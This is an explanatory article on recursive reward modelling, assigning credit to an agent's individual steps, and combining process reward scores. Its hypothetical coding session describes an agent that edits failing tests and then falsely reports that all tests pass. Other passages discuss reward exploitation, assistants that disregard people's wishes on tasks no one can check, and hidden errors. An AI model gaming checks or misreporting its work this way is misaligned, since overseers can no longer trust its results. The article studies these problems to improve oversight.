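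Jan Leike gave the example of an agent that designs computer chips in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The agent's plans are too complicated even for an expert to follow, but the expert knows what matters in a chip, such as how many operations it performs per second and how hot it gets. A separate assistant evaluates each of these and produces a benchmark result or a report. The expert reads the results and combines them into feedback on the design. If the heat report is too hard to judge, the expert lists what matters in such a report and trains more assistants to evaluate those things. This division continues until people can judge every lowest-level task directly. Training starts with those tasks and works upwards.

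Consulting this tree of people and assistants about every design would take far too long. Leike therefore suggested *distilling* it, which means training a single reward model to predict the tree's evaluations. The chip-designing agent then trains on the reward model's predictions.

### What the proposal does about credit

The tree produces a better-informed score, but it is still one score for the whole chip. A bad report on heat doesn't show which of the agent's design decisions caused the problem. Leike and colleagues left the agent to work that out through reinforcement learning, so users need only judge outcomes. A user with useful hints can add them as shaping rewards.

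The proposal divides evaluation mainly by aspect, such as speed or heat, rather than by step. Leike and colleagues discussed finer feedback separately, as *hierarchical feedback*. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of the agent makes high-level decisions and another carries them out, and they suggested dividing the reward model similarly. For the novel, low-level feedback would cover spelling, fluency and tone, while high-level feedback would cover plot and character. If the two hierarchies work on matching timescales, each level of the reward model can train the corresponding level of the agent. A score for the plot would then apply to perhaps 30 decisions about chapters, instead of more than 100,000 tokens. Leike and colleagues said only that this might avoid some hard problems of long-term credit assignment, and they reported no experiment.

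*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) also discusses credit assignment, but for a different reason. It compares recursive reward modelling with a method that trains a model to maximize immediate approval. Recursive reward modelling can reward results that arrive much later, so it might solve credit-assignment problems that the other method can't. That advantage comes from reinforcement learning on long-term rewards, not from the recursion.

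Using the tree to turn a coarse rating into step rewards therefore extends the 2018 proposal. The example below shows which parts come from the proposal and which are new.

### One rating for a coding session

Suppose a user asks an agent to add an invoice export to their company's accounting software. In 32 tool calls, the agent reads the existing code and writes the export function and tests for it. Two tests fail because the function rounds incorrectly. The agent changes the numbers the tests expect instead of fixing the function, then reports that all tests pass. The user opens one exported file, sees nothing wrong and rates the session 8 out of 10. If the average rating for this task is 5, uniform credit gives every call +3, including the calls that altered the tests.

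Now the user gets three assistants. One compares the exported totals with the database and finds an invoice that is off by a penny. Another examines the changes to the tests and points to the altered numbers. The third compares the agent's report with the log. The user checks each finding, which takes a few minutes, and lowers the rating to 3. This is recursive reward modelling as Leike and colleagues described it. Every call gets −2, which reverses the direction of training, but the careful reading at the start gets the same penalty as the altered tests.

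The user needs a second level of assistance when they can't check a finding themselves. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discussed a bug that only a complicated test case can demonstrate. The user may then need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test case.

To get step rewards, the user and the assistants could also estimate, after each part of the session, the final rating they expect if the agent continues from there. The numbers below are invented.

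| Part of the session | Calls | Expected rating before | Expected rating after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code | 1–8 | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Writes the function, with the rounding error | 9–18 | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Writes tests that reveal the error | 19–26 | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Alters the tests | 27–30 | 6.5 | 3.2 | −3.3 |
| Reports that all tests pass | 31–32 | 3.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

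The credits add up to −2, which is the session's rating minus the average, and each credit estimates the change in value across one part. Ratings of how well the agent did each part would not measure that change. For example, the export function might deserve 4 out of 10 as code, but it does little harm if the agent usually fixes errors that its tests reveal.

To make these estimates, people and assistants need to know what the agent tends to do next, and they could easily get that wrong. An assistant that has seen the ending may also blame earlier steps too much, so it should see the log only up to the point it is judging. If the company saved a snapshot after call 26, it could run several continuations from there and compare their average rating with the estimate of 6.5. A reward model could then learn to make such estimates for new sessions, but it would need updating as the agent improved.

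### Is evaluation easier than production?

Recursive reward modelling works only if people with assistants can judge work that they couldn't produce. Leike defends this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay supporting OpenAI's approach. One piece of evidence is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. The committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, so reviewers identify very good work more reliably than they judge ordinary papers.

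The essay also gives exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than spotting a forgery, and buyers of food supplements can't tell what is in them without a laboratory. Leike and colleagues exclude yes-or-no questions, which anyone can answer without effort, but argue that evaluation is again easier than answering if the user also asks for an explanation. In the 2019 interview, Leike doubted that the method suits moral philosophy. A person can judge whether a book on ethics is original or interesting, but it is unclear what would show that its conclusions are right.

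A harder case is an agent that makes its mistakes difficult to find. Critics point to *obfuscated arguments*, which contain an error that even a capable opponent can't locate. An agent might claim that a huge number is prime, and refuting this by finding a divisor could take far too long. Leike replies that people can understand statistical tests for prime numbers and accept their results as evidence. If an agent can't provide evidence for a claim, the user should reject any work that relies on it. This keeps out hidden errors, but it also rejects correct work based on reliable hunches that the agent can't justify. Leike concedes that if a program seems too suspicious to run, writing a new one may be easier than checking it.

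The assumption also holds less well for steps than for outcomes, since judging whether call 14 was a good move requires some idea of the alternatives. Assistants help when a step contains a definite fault, because confirming a fault is easier than finding it. They help less when there is no fault to confirm, as with a correct but pointless step or a sensible gamble that failed.

### What the assistants leave out

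If the assistants report on a chip's speed and heat but nobody checks its price, the agent can gain reward by making the chip faster, however expensive it becomes. Leike and colleagues therefore require the division of the evaluation to be exhaustive. They propose training one agent to divide the evaluation and another to point out what the division omits. Real-world results could also show what the evaluation missed. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike expected human experts to write the divisions at first, perhaps three to five levels deep, and agents to propose them only in the distant future.

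A second agent may overlook the same things as the first, especially if both come from the same model. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a list of criteria for judging each of two attempts at the same task, and only 43% of the criteria in one list had a match in the other. A model with 27 billion parameters reproduced 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria. Some of the difference is legitimate, because different attempts go wrong in different ways. But the low overlap suggests that one pass by one model misses many useful criteria, and that merging lists from several passes is worthwhile.

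Dividing work into steps creates further gaps in the feedback. Two functions may each be correct while one uses euros and the other cents, so an assistant that sees only one of them won't find the fault. An omission, such as not backing up a database before changing it, has no step of its own, so the judge in DRACO has to assign it to the step where it mattered most. An additional assistant could look for conflicts between parts, but it would have to understand most of the project, which is what dividing the work was meant to avoid.

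### Errors at one level and the next

Assistants and the people who train them make mistakes. In the interview, Leike explained that errors at the first level make the training signals for the second slightly wrong, so the second may be less accurate, and so on up the tree. He named this as one of two main research questions. The other was whether reward modelling works well enough without recursion, because the whole tree can't be reliable if its parts aren't.

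The 2018 paper suggests ways to reduce errors, such as using several agents for each job or training agents to look for one another's mistakes. If errors stay within a bound, one could argue that the whole tree is safe by showing that the first level is sound and that each sound level produces another, as in a proof by induction. The paper leaves open whether such a bound exists.

How far an assistant's errors spread probably depends on the kind of error. A user can check the evidence for a reported bug and ignore the report if it's wrong, but a missed bug leaves nothing to check, so the error passes into the rating. Assistants should therefore probably report too many possible faults rather than too few, as long as people have time to check them.

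Reward model mistakes that an agent can exploit are worse than random ones. In the Atari game Hero, players score points by shooting spiders. An agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away, because its reward model rewarded shots that seemed about to hit. More human feedback can correct such behaviour once somebody notices it. In a deep tree, people would need help noticing it from assistants whose own reward models might have similar flaws.

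In the 2023 talk, Leike also worried that an assistant may learn to recognize tasks that people can't check and disregard people's wishes on those tasks. A partial remedy is to have people judge a random sample of its work level by level, evaluating each assistant's contribution separately. Hubinger adds that the models in the tree might each pursue a different final result and compete to control the outcome, and regards the safety of the complete tree as a very open question.

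Researchers are still interested in the general idea despite these problems. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems, part of the first line of defence against misaligned models. Monitoring and restricted access form a second line in case the first fails.

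### Books and critiques

Recursive reward modelling is hard to test because the task must be too difficult for people to judge alone but easy enough for existing models, and the experimenters still need a way to know the right answer.

An OpenAI project from 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, came close to the original proposal. A version of GPT-3 summarized short sections of a novel, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People judged each summary against the text it was based on. At the higher levels, that text was the model's earlier summaries, so the raters didn't have to read the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

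This arrangement also gives fairly precise feedback. If a section summary leaves out a murder, raters can mark down that summary without penalising the one above it, whose source never mentioned the murder. But raters at the higher levels can't notice the omission, because the murder is missing from their source too. The feedback also came from separate human judgements of the parts, not from a rating of the final summary.

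*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, from OpenAI in 2022, tested one level of help. A model wrote critiques of short summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In the essay on OpenAI's approach, Leike calls this effect surprisingly strong for a task that isn't hard for people, but suggests the raters may not have been very careful.

People had deliberately inserted flaws into some of the summaries, so the experimenters had known errors to look for. Leike recommends a general version of this design, in which someone adds a subtle flaw to a real answer and each rater sees either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant. Experimenters can then measure whether the assistant helps people find the flaw. However, an assistant might recognize inserted flaws by their style, in which case the results would exaggerate how well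 it finds natural ones.

The project also compared the flaws a model could recognize with those it mentioned in its critiques. The gap was smaller than Leike expected, but it didn't shrink as models grew. Larger models may therefore still leave out some flaws they can recognize.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested more levels. One participant answers a question, another criticizes the answer, a third criticizes the criticism, and so on. The idea is that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, just as judging an answer may be easier than producing it. Experiments with people, AI models and both together gave encouraging results, but they concerned judgements of answers and didn't divide credit among the steps that produced those answers.

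### DRACO

Several methods from 2026 credit individual steps. DRACO trains agents on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as those for music and payments. It assumes that no program can check whether the agent succeeded. GPT-5.4 writes criteria for each task and adds more after reading six attempts at it. For a task that involved following certain artists on Spotify, one criterion was to use only the user's own playlists. A judge then marks each attempt as passing or failing every criterion that applies, and cites the steps responsible. With $p$ passes and $f$ fails, an attempt's reward is $(p-f)/(p+f)$. GRPO turns this reward into an advantage $A$ for the whole attempt.

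DRACO then redistributes that advantage over the steps. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the fraction of passes among the verdicts that cite it. A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. In an attempt with a positive advantage, the step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$. In an attempt with a negative advantage, it is $1-Q_j$. Every token in the step then gets the advantage

$$a_j = A\,\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

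where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the total over all steps. The sum over all tokens is still $A \times N$, as with uniform credit. Dividing by $n_j$ means that a step can't gain more total credit by being longer.

Gandhi and colleagues trace one real attempt through the calculation. The last column below gives each step's share of the total credit.

| Step | Passes citing it | Fails citing it | Quality | Share |
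|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14% |

The attempt failed three of its five criteria, but the others in its group did worse, so its advantage was positive. Training reinforced even steps 4 and 6, though only a third as much as steps 1 and 2. DRACO can ignore a bad step in a better-than-average attempt but can't penalize it. The evidence for the best steps is also weak, because their perfect scores come from a single broad criterion linked to six of the seven steps. These credits summarize a judge's verdicts and don't estimate how much each step changed the chance of success.

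The next table gives success rates for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The challenge tasks include apps that the agent hadn't seen in training, and the banking tasks come from a separate benchmark, τ-bench.

| Training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Unit tests, uniform credit | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric, uniform credit | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
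| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Task-specific rubrics, uniform credit | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Task-specific rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came without step credit. With task-specific rubrics, step credit added 3.2, 2.2 and 0.7 points. With the fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on the normal tasks and lowered the other two results. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that criteria must be specific enough to point to particular steps. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also acknowledge that better performance doesn't prove the credit went to the right steps.

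Another of their experiments bears on how errors might spread in a recursive scheme. When the model being trained judged its own attempts, it still reached 81.1% on the normal tasks. The researchers also had a simpler version of this self-judge check criteria that GPT-5.4 had already judged. It passed 30.4% of the criteria GPT-5.4 had failed, and failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. Its rate of lenient verdicts rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. GPT-5.4 isn't always right, but a tree of assistants built from the same model could plausibly become more lenient too.

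### TRCA and WorkRover

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has an AI model write a list of rubric items for each type of task before training. Some items describe useful evidence, such as finding the egg that the agent has to heat. Others describe progress, such as putting the egg in the microwave, or invalid actions, such as a command that the simulation can't execute. During training, the method checks each step against these items without calling a judge model.

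A step earns two kinds of reward. The first adds points for evidence and progress and subtracts points for invalid actions, every time they occur. The second pays only when the agent satisfies a positive item for the first time, so finding the same egg again earns nothing. It equals the increase in a running total $\Phi$ of the items covered so far:

$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

This has the form of potential-based shaping, but $\Phi$ doesn't return to zero at the end. The agent therefore keeps the extra reward even if it fails the task, and the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

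Rewarding partial progress is useful when success is rare. In early attempts by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. After training with TRCA, the model succeeded on 92.0% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 77.9% for GRPO and 86.7% for GiGPO. On WebShop, it succeeded on 78.4%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO and 65.0% for GiGPO. These are averages over three training runs. TRCA also groups similar states, as GiGPO does, so the comparison with GiGPO gives a better idea of what the rubric adds. Both benchmarks consist of a few familiar kinds of task, and writing a useful rubric in advance would be much harder for open-ended programming.

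*WorkRover* (2026) tracks dependencies between steps. If one turn reads a table and a later turn uses it to compute a result that passes a check, the two can share the credit. In the accounting example, this could reward the early step of reading the code, which a judge might overlook because its benefit came later. WorkRover adds this credit to the advantage of the whole attempt and subtracts a penalty for tool errors and unproductive repetition.

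The book project and recursive self-critiquing are the only work described here that tests more than one level of assistance. The three methods that assign credit to an agent's steps have a single level of evaluation, with no assistants to help check the evaluator's judgments.

| Work | Form of assistance | More than one level | Feedback on parts or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries, 2021 | Earlier summaries help people judge later ones | Yes | Separate human judgements of each part |
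| Critiques, 2022 | A model points out flaws to people | No | No |
| Recursive self-critiquing, 2025 | Critiques of critiques | Yes | No |
| DRACO, 2026 | A judge applies criteria and cites steps | No | Yes |
| TRCA, 2026 | A model writes the rubric before training | No | Yes |
| WorkRover, 2026 | A verifier's results, traced through dependencies | No | Yes |

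## How do errors in step checks affect the combined score?

DRACO's judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a process reward model scores each step. To choose between solutions, or to reward a whole attempt, developers need an *aggregation rule* to combine these judgements into one score. Maths problems are convenient for testing these rules because a program can often check whether the solution with the best combined score has the right answer.

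Suppose a process reward model gives step $t$ of an $n$-step solution a probability $p_t$ of being correct. Four rules are common:

$$S_{\text{product}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t, \qquad S_{\text{min}} = \min_t p_t, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t, \qquad S_{\text{last}} = p_n$$

Here are their scores for four invented solutions:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
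|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps at 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The same, but one middle step at 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 40 steps at 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product is the probability that every step is correct if each $p_t$ is the chance that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are. If the scores ignore the earlier steps, the product is right only when errors are independent. The product also favours short solutions, so the ten-step solution gets a higher combined score than the first one even though each of its steps has a lower score.

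The minimum step score equals the probability that every step is correct only if the weakest step is wrong whenever any other step is. Otherwise it is too high. For the first solution, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.20, if no two steps are ever wrong together, to 0.98. The step scores alone can't narrow this range because they don't show how errors in different steps are related.

The mean lets good steps make up for a bad one, so it ranks the solution with an almost certain error above the third solution. This may suit a general measure of tidiness, and *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses the share of valid steps as its process score, but the mean works badly for a chain of deductions. *PRISM* (2026) reduces the problem by adding a verdict on the final answer. The score stays below 0.3 if the verifier marks the answer wrong and is at least 0.5 if it marks the answer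 right, so the share of correct steps only affects the ranking among solutions with the same verdict.

The last-step rule makes sense when each score already accounts for all earlier steps, as a value estimate does. The rule then uses a process reward model as an outcome reward model.

Using the product or minimum to predict whether the final answer is right also requires assuming that the answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) states this assumption as a definition of step correctness. The second part is often false for real solutions, because some mistakes cancel out or never affect the answer.

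### Forty steps and a 5% error rate

Suppose a checker marks each step as sound or flawed, and rejects a solution if it flags any step. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, a correct solution with 40 steps passes with probability $0.95^{40}$, or 13%. If it wrongly flags only 1% of sound steps, 67% of these correct solutions pass. To pass 95% of them, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 780.

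Suppose the checker also catches a real error 70% of the time. A solution with one error passes only if the checker misses that error and raises no false flag on the other 39 steps, which has a probability of $0.3 \times 0.95^{39}$, or 4%. The checker therefore flags 96% of solutions with one error and 87% of correct ones. The last two columns below assume that half of all solutions are correct and the rest have one error.

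| False flags per sound step | Correct solutions flagged | Flawed solutions flagged | Flagged solutions that are flawed | Passed solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 96% | 52% | 76% |
| 1% | 33% | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 71% | 95% | 77% |

At the 5% false-flag rate, a flag raises the chance that a solution is flawed only from 50% to 52%. A pass is stronger evidence, and nearly as strong at 5% as at 0.1%, because a correct solution is $(1-f)/(1-d)$ times as likely to pass as one with a single error, where $f$ is the false-flag rate and $d$ is the catch rate. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of steps. Reducing false flags mainly increases the share of solutions that pass, which is only 8% in the first row.

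Counting the flags doesn't help much either. At the 5% rate, a correct solution gets 2.0 flags on average and a solution with one error gets 2.65, but both counts typically vary by about 1.4 by chance.

The checker is even worse at locating the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every step has the same chance of error, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. The same formula applies to false flags. If each correct step has a 5% chance of being flagged, about half of correct solutions have a false flag by step 14. If the real error is at step 20, the first flag falls on it only 26% of the time. Training that penalized the first flagged step would usually penalize the wrong one, even though the verdict on the whole solution was right. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore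 score the verdict and the identification of the error separately. One of their test sets consists of arguments with the right verdict on whether a program works but the wrong explanation of what is wrong with it.

Dividing a response into fewer, larger steps gives the checker fewer chances to wrongly flag a step. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) joins neighbouring steps when one is shorter than 12 tokens, so that each has enough content to judge. The reduction in wrong flags disappears if the checker makes proportionally more mistakes on larger steps.

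### Correlation, calibration and thresholds

The 13% figure depends on false flags being independent. Suppose the checker misreads one problem in ten and flags half the steps in those solutions, but makes no false flags in the other nine. It still flags 5% of sound steps, yet 90% of correct solutions pass. Such clustering is plausible, since a checker that treats a notation as an error will flag it every time it appears.

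Correlated errors do more harm when developers repeat a check to make it more reliable. With three independent runs and a majority vote on each step, false flags would fall from 5% to 0.7% and the catch rate would rise from 70% to 78%. About 75% of correct 40-step solutions would then pass. If the three runs always made the same mistakes, the vote would leave both rates unchanged. Repeated runs of one model probably fall between these two cases.

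*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that accepts a proof only after verifying every step, and rechecks any flagged step before rejecting the proof. If the recheck upheld one false flag in five, a 5% false-flag rate would fall to 1%. However, the agent also flags steps that use specialist conventions it handles poorly, and a recheck by the same model is unlikely to correct those errors.

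A score is *calibrated* if steps scored 0.97 are correct 97% of the time. Small calibration errors grow when step scores are multiplied. If every step really has a 99% chance of being correct but is scored 0.97, the product over 40 steps is 0.30 instead of 0.67. This wouldn't change the ranking of equally long solutions, but it could change the ranking of solutions of different lengths or whether a solution meets a fixed pass mark.

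The same problem arises with lists of criteria. Tomihari and Ichikawa (*LLM-as-an-Improver*, 2026) multiply a solution's scores on several required criteria, but they warn that the product isn't an established probability and that its scale depends on the number of criteria. Five criteria scored at 0.9 give a product of 0.59. Splitting each criterion into two that also score 0.9 lowers the product to 0.35 for the same work. Overlapping criteria can also penalize one fault twice.

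A single number per step also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. For scores learned from continuations, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs both a score and an estimate of that score's reliability. The paper's search procedure uses this estimate to decide when to stop and which uncertain partial solution to extend.

A stricter threshold for flagging steps catches more flawed solutions but also rejects more sound ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a verifier *under-critical* when it accepts a flawed solution and *over-critical* when it rejects a sound one. When Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if its probability of being bad exceeded 20%, because the model was slightly biased towards approving steps. A good threshold also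 depends on the solution's length, since one that works for eight steps may reject most correct solutions with forty.

### How much the rule has mattered

In practice, the choice of rule has usually made little difference to the results. Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores. They tested two rules and, because their labellers could mark an ambiguous step as neutral, two ways of counting neutral steps. The table shows the percentage of 500 problems for which the reward model picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates.

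| Neutral steps count as | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Incorrect | 77.4 | 77.8 |

The largest difference is four problems. Lightman and colleagues also mention the product's slight bias against long solutions.

*Math-Shepherd* scored each solution by its lowest step score. It also tried combining this with voting, by adding up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. With 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, majority voting alone solved 45.4% of MATH-500, the minimum alone solved 47.0%, and the combination solved 48.1%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the combination was less accurate than the minimum alone, at 92.5% compared with 93.3%. Lightman and colleagues tried a similar combination and saw no noticeable gain.

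Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the right rule for combining step scores depends on how the reward model learned them. If each score is the chance that its step is correct, the product and minimum are reasonable. A model trained on continuations estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying its scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and the last score should be best. They compared the rules by using each to choose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are average accuracies on seven benchmarks.

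| Reward model | Source of step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Continuations | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Implicit rewards | 62.0 | 63.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and an AI judge | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |

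The theory is sensible, but the results only partly support it. Of the two models trained on continuations, one did best with the last score and the other did worst with it. For the first model, the last score's advantage also disappeared when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, with 69.3% for the last score and 69.5% for the product.

The rules often agree, partly because a single very low score determines the minimum and pulls down the product. In four of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, and for those solutions the last-step rule gives the same result as the minimum. Another reason is that solutions to the same problem tend to have similar lengths. The choice of rule should matter more when lengths vary, when a system must accept or reject a single solution, or when a model trains on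 the score and can learn to exploit the rule.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the error-finding test that Nikulkov later used to compare reward models. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school (GSM8K) to olympiad level (Omni-MATH). Only the first wrong step in a solution counts, because it is often debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is correct.

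Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise supplied the labels. Three people examined each solution, and others joined until three agreed, up to five in total. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed, so the benchmark may be missing some of the hardest cases. Even with a reference solution to consult, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained.

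The main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the first error, and $a_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A checker that accepts everything scores zero. On the OlympiadBench problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd passed 93.8% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 7.4% of flawed ones, which gives a score of 13.7.

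According to the annotations, 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K also contained a wrong step, as did 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These solutions came from 2024 models, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. But the rate rose with difficulty, so checking final answers is least informative about the reasoning on the hardest problems.

ProcessBench solutions average only five to nine steps, so results on them understate the effect of repeated checks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 85.5% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. If its false flags were independent across steps, that pass rate would imply a false-flag rate of about 1.8% per step, and the model would pass only 49% of sound solutions with 40 steps.

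### Finding errors and picking answers

Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model can be good at picking answers but poor at finding errors. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources and tested it on both tasks.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
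| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| AI judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data, but lower best-of-8 accuracy than the new continuation labels. The best-of-8 differences are small, and all four models did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%, so these results don't show that human labels are worse for choosing answers. Best-of-8 accuracy seems to hardly distinguish these models, while ProcessBench separates them clearly.

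Best-of-N selection counts only the final answer, so penalizing bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer doesn't improve a reward model's results and may worsen them. On ProcessBench solutions with correct answers but wrong steps, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data located 4% of the errors, compared with 38% for the one trained on human labels.

The two abilities needn't conflict. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which an AI judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. In a trial, this left about 40% of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on a larger dataset filtered the same way, and it beat all four models in the table on both tests. Step-level signals still help most with locating errors. In *StepWiser* (2025), judges trained on these signals clearly outperformed judges trained only on final answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning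 State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for ProcessBench.

### Checking steps or judging the whole

If the aim is only to choose a good answer, one score for the whole solution can work as well as scoring each step. Zhang and colleagues compared their 72-billion-parameter process reward model with an outcome reward model of the same size. The process model was slightly better at choosing among eight solutions (69.3% against 68.9%). It was slightly worse on a different set of benchmarks with 64 solutions (59.2% against 60.5%). It was far better at finding errors, scoring 78.3 on ProcessBench against 38.9 for the outcome model.

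Outside mathematics, step scores have done less well. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on questions from 14 subjects. Some models output a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Among the direct scorers, process models beat outcome models in mathematics but only matched them across the 14 subjects. The most reliable type overall was an outcome model that wrote out its reasoning about the whole solution, while the process model that did this for each step was not competitive.

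Lee and colleagues prove that step-by-step scoring becomes riskier as solutions get longer, much as in the 40-step example. A checker that stops at the first mistake also rejects a solution that later notices and corrects it. The researchers kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the labels, which required one match for a whole solution but a match at every step for the process model. This left about 172,000 whole-solution checks and 94,000 step-by-step checks. It also changed the mix of solution lengths, presumably because long solutions rarely matched at every step. The step labels came from another language model, while the answer labels were exact, so the comparison reflects label quality as well as the difference between judging steps and judging whole solutions.

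For long proofs, checking each part separately works better than checking the whole proof in one pass. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite each proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked each module separately, assuming that the results that module relied on were correct. In the baseline, the same model read the whole proof and marked the wrong steps in a single pass. Both methods judged steps, but the modular one gave the model much less text to consider at a time.

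On 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs, and the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, the modular method found considerably more of the errors, again with fewer false alarms. Each method had eight runs, but one modular run needs many more model calls, so the comparison doesn't equalize compute. Some of the "false" alarms in the papers may be real errors that nobody has reported.

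Barkallah and colleagues use another model call, rather than a fixed formula, to weigh all the objections from one run together. They set the level of strictness for deciding which objections matter, so a typo need not cause a proof to be rejected. Across runs they are stricter and reject a proof if any run reports an error, so more runs catch more errors but also reject more sound proofs. If each step of a correct 40-step proof had a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the proof would pass one run 67% of the time but eight independent runs only 4% of the time.

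Judging the whole solution remains a strong alternative to checking its steps. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies a solution only if it can build and verify a step-by-step record of the reasoning. It certified 105 solutions, of which 91.4% were correct. A Claude Opus judge that read each solution as a whole and could abstain certified 148, of which 90.5% were correct, so it approved many more correct solutions at almost the same precision. But the two made different mistakes. Of the 52 solutions that only the judge certified, 10 were wrong. By subtraction, both certified 96, of which 4 were wrong, so requiring both to agree would have raised precision to about 96%.

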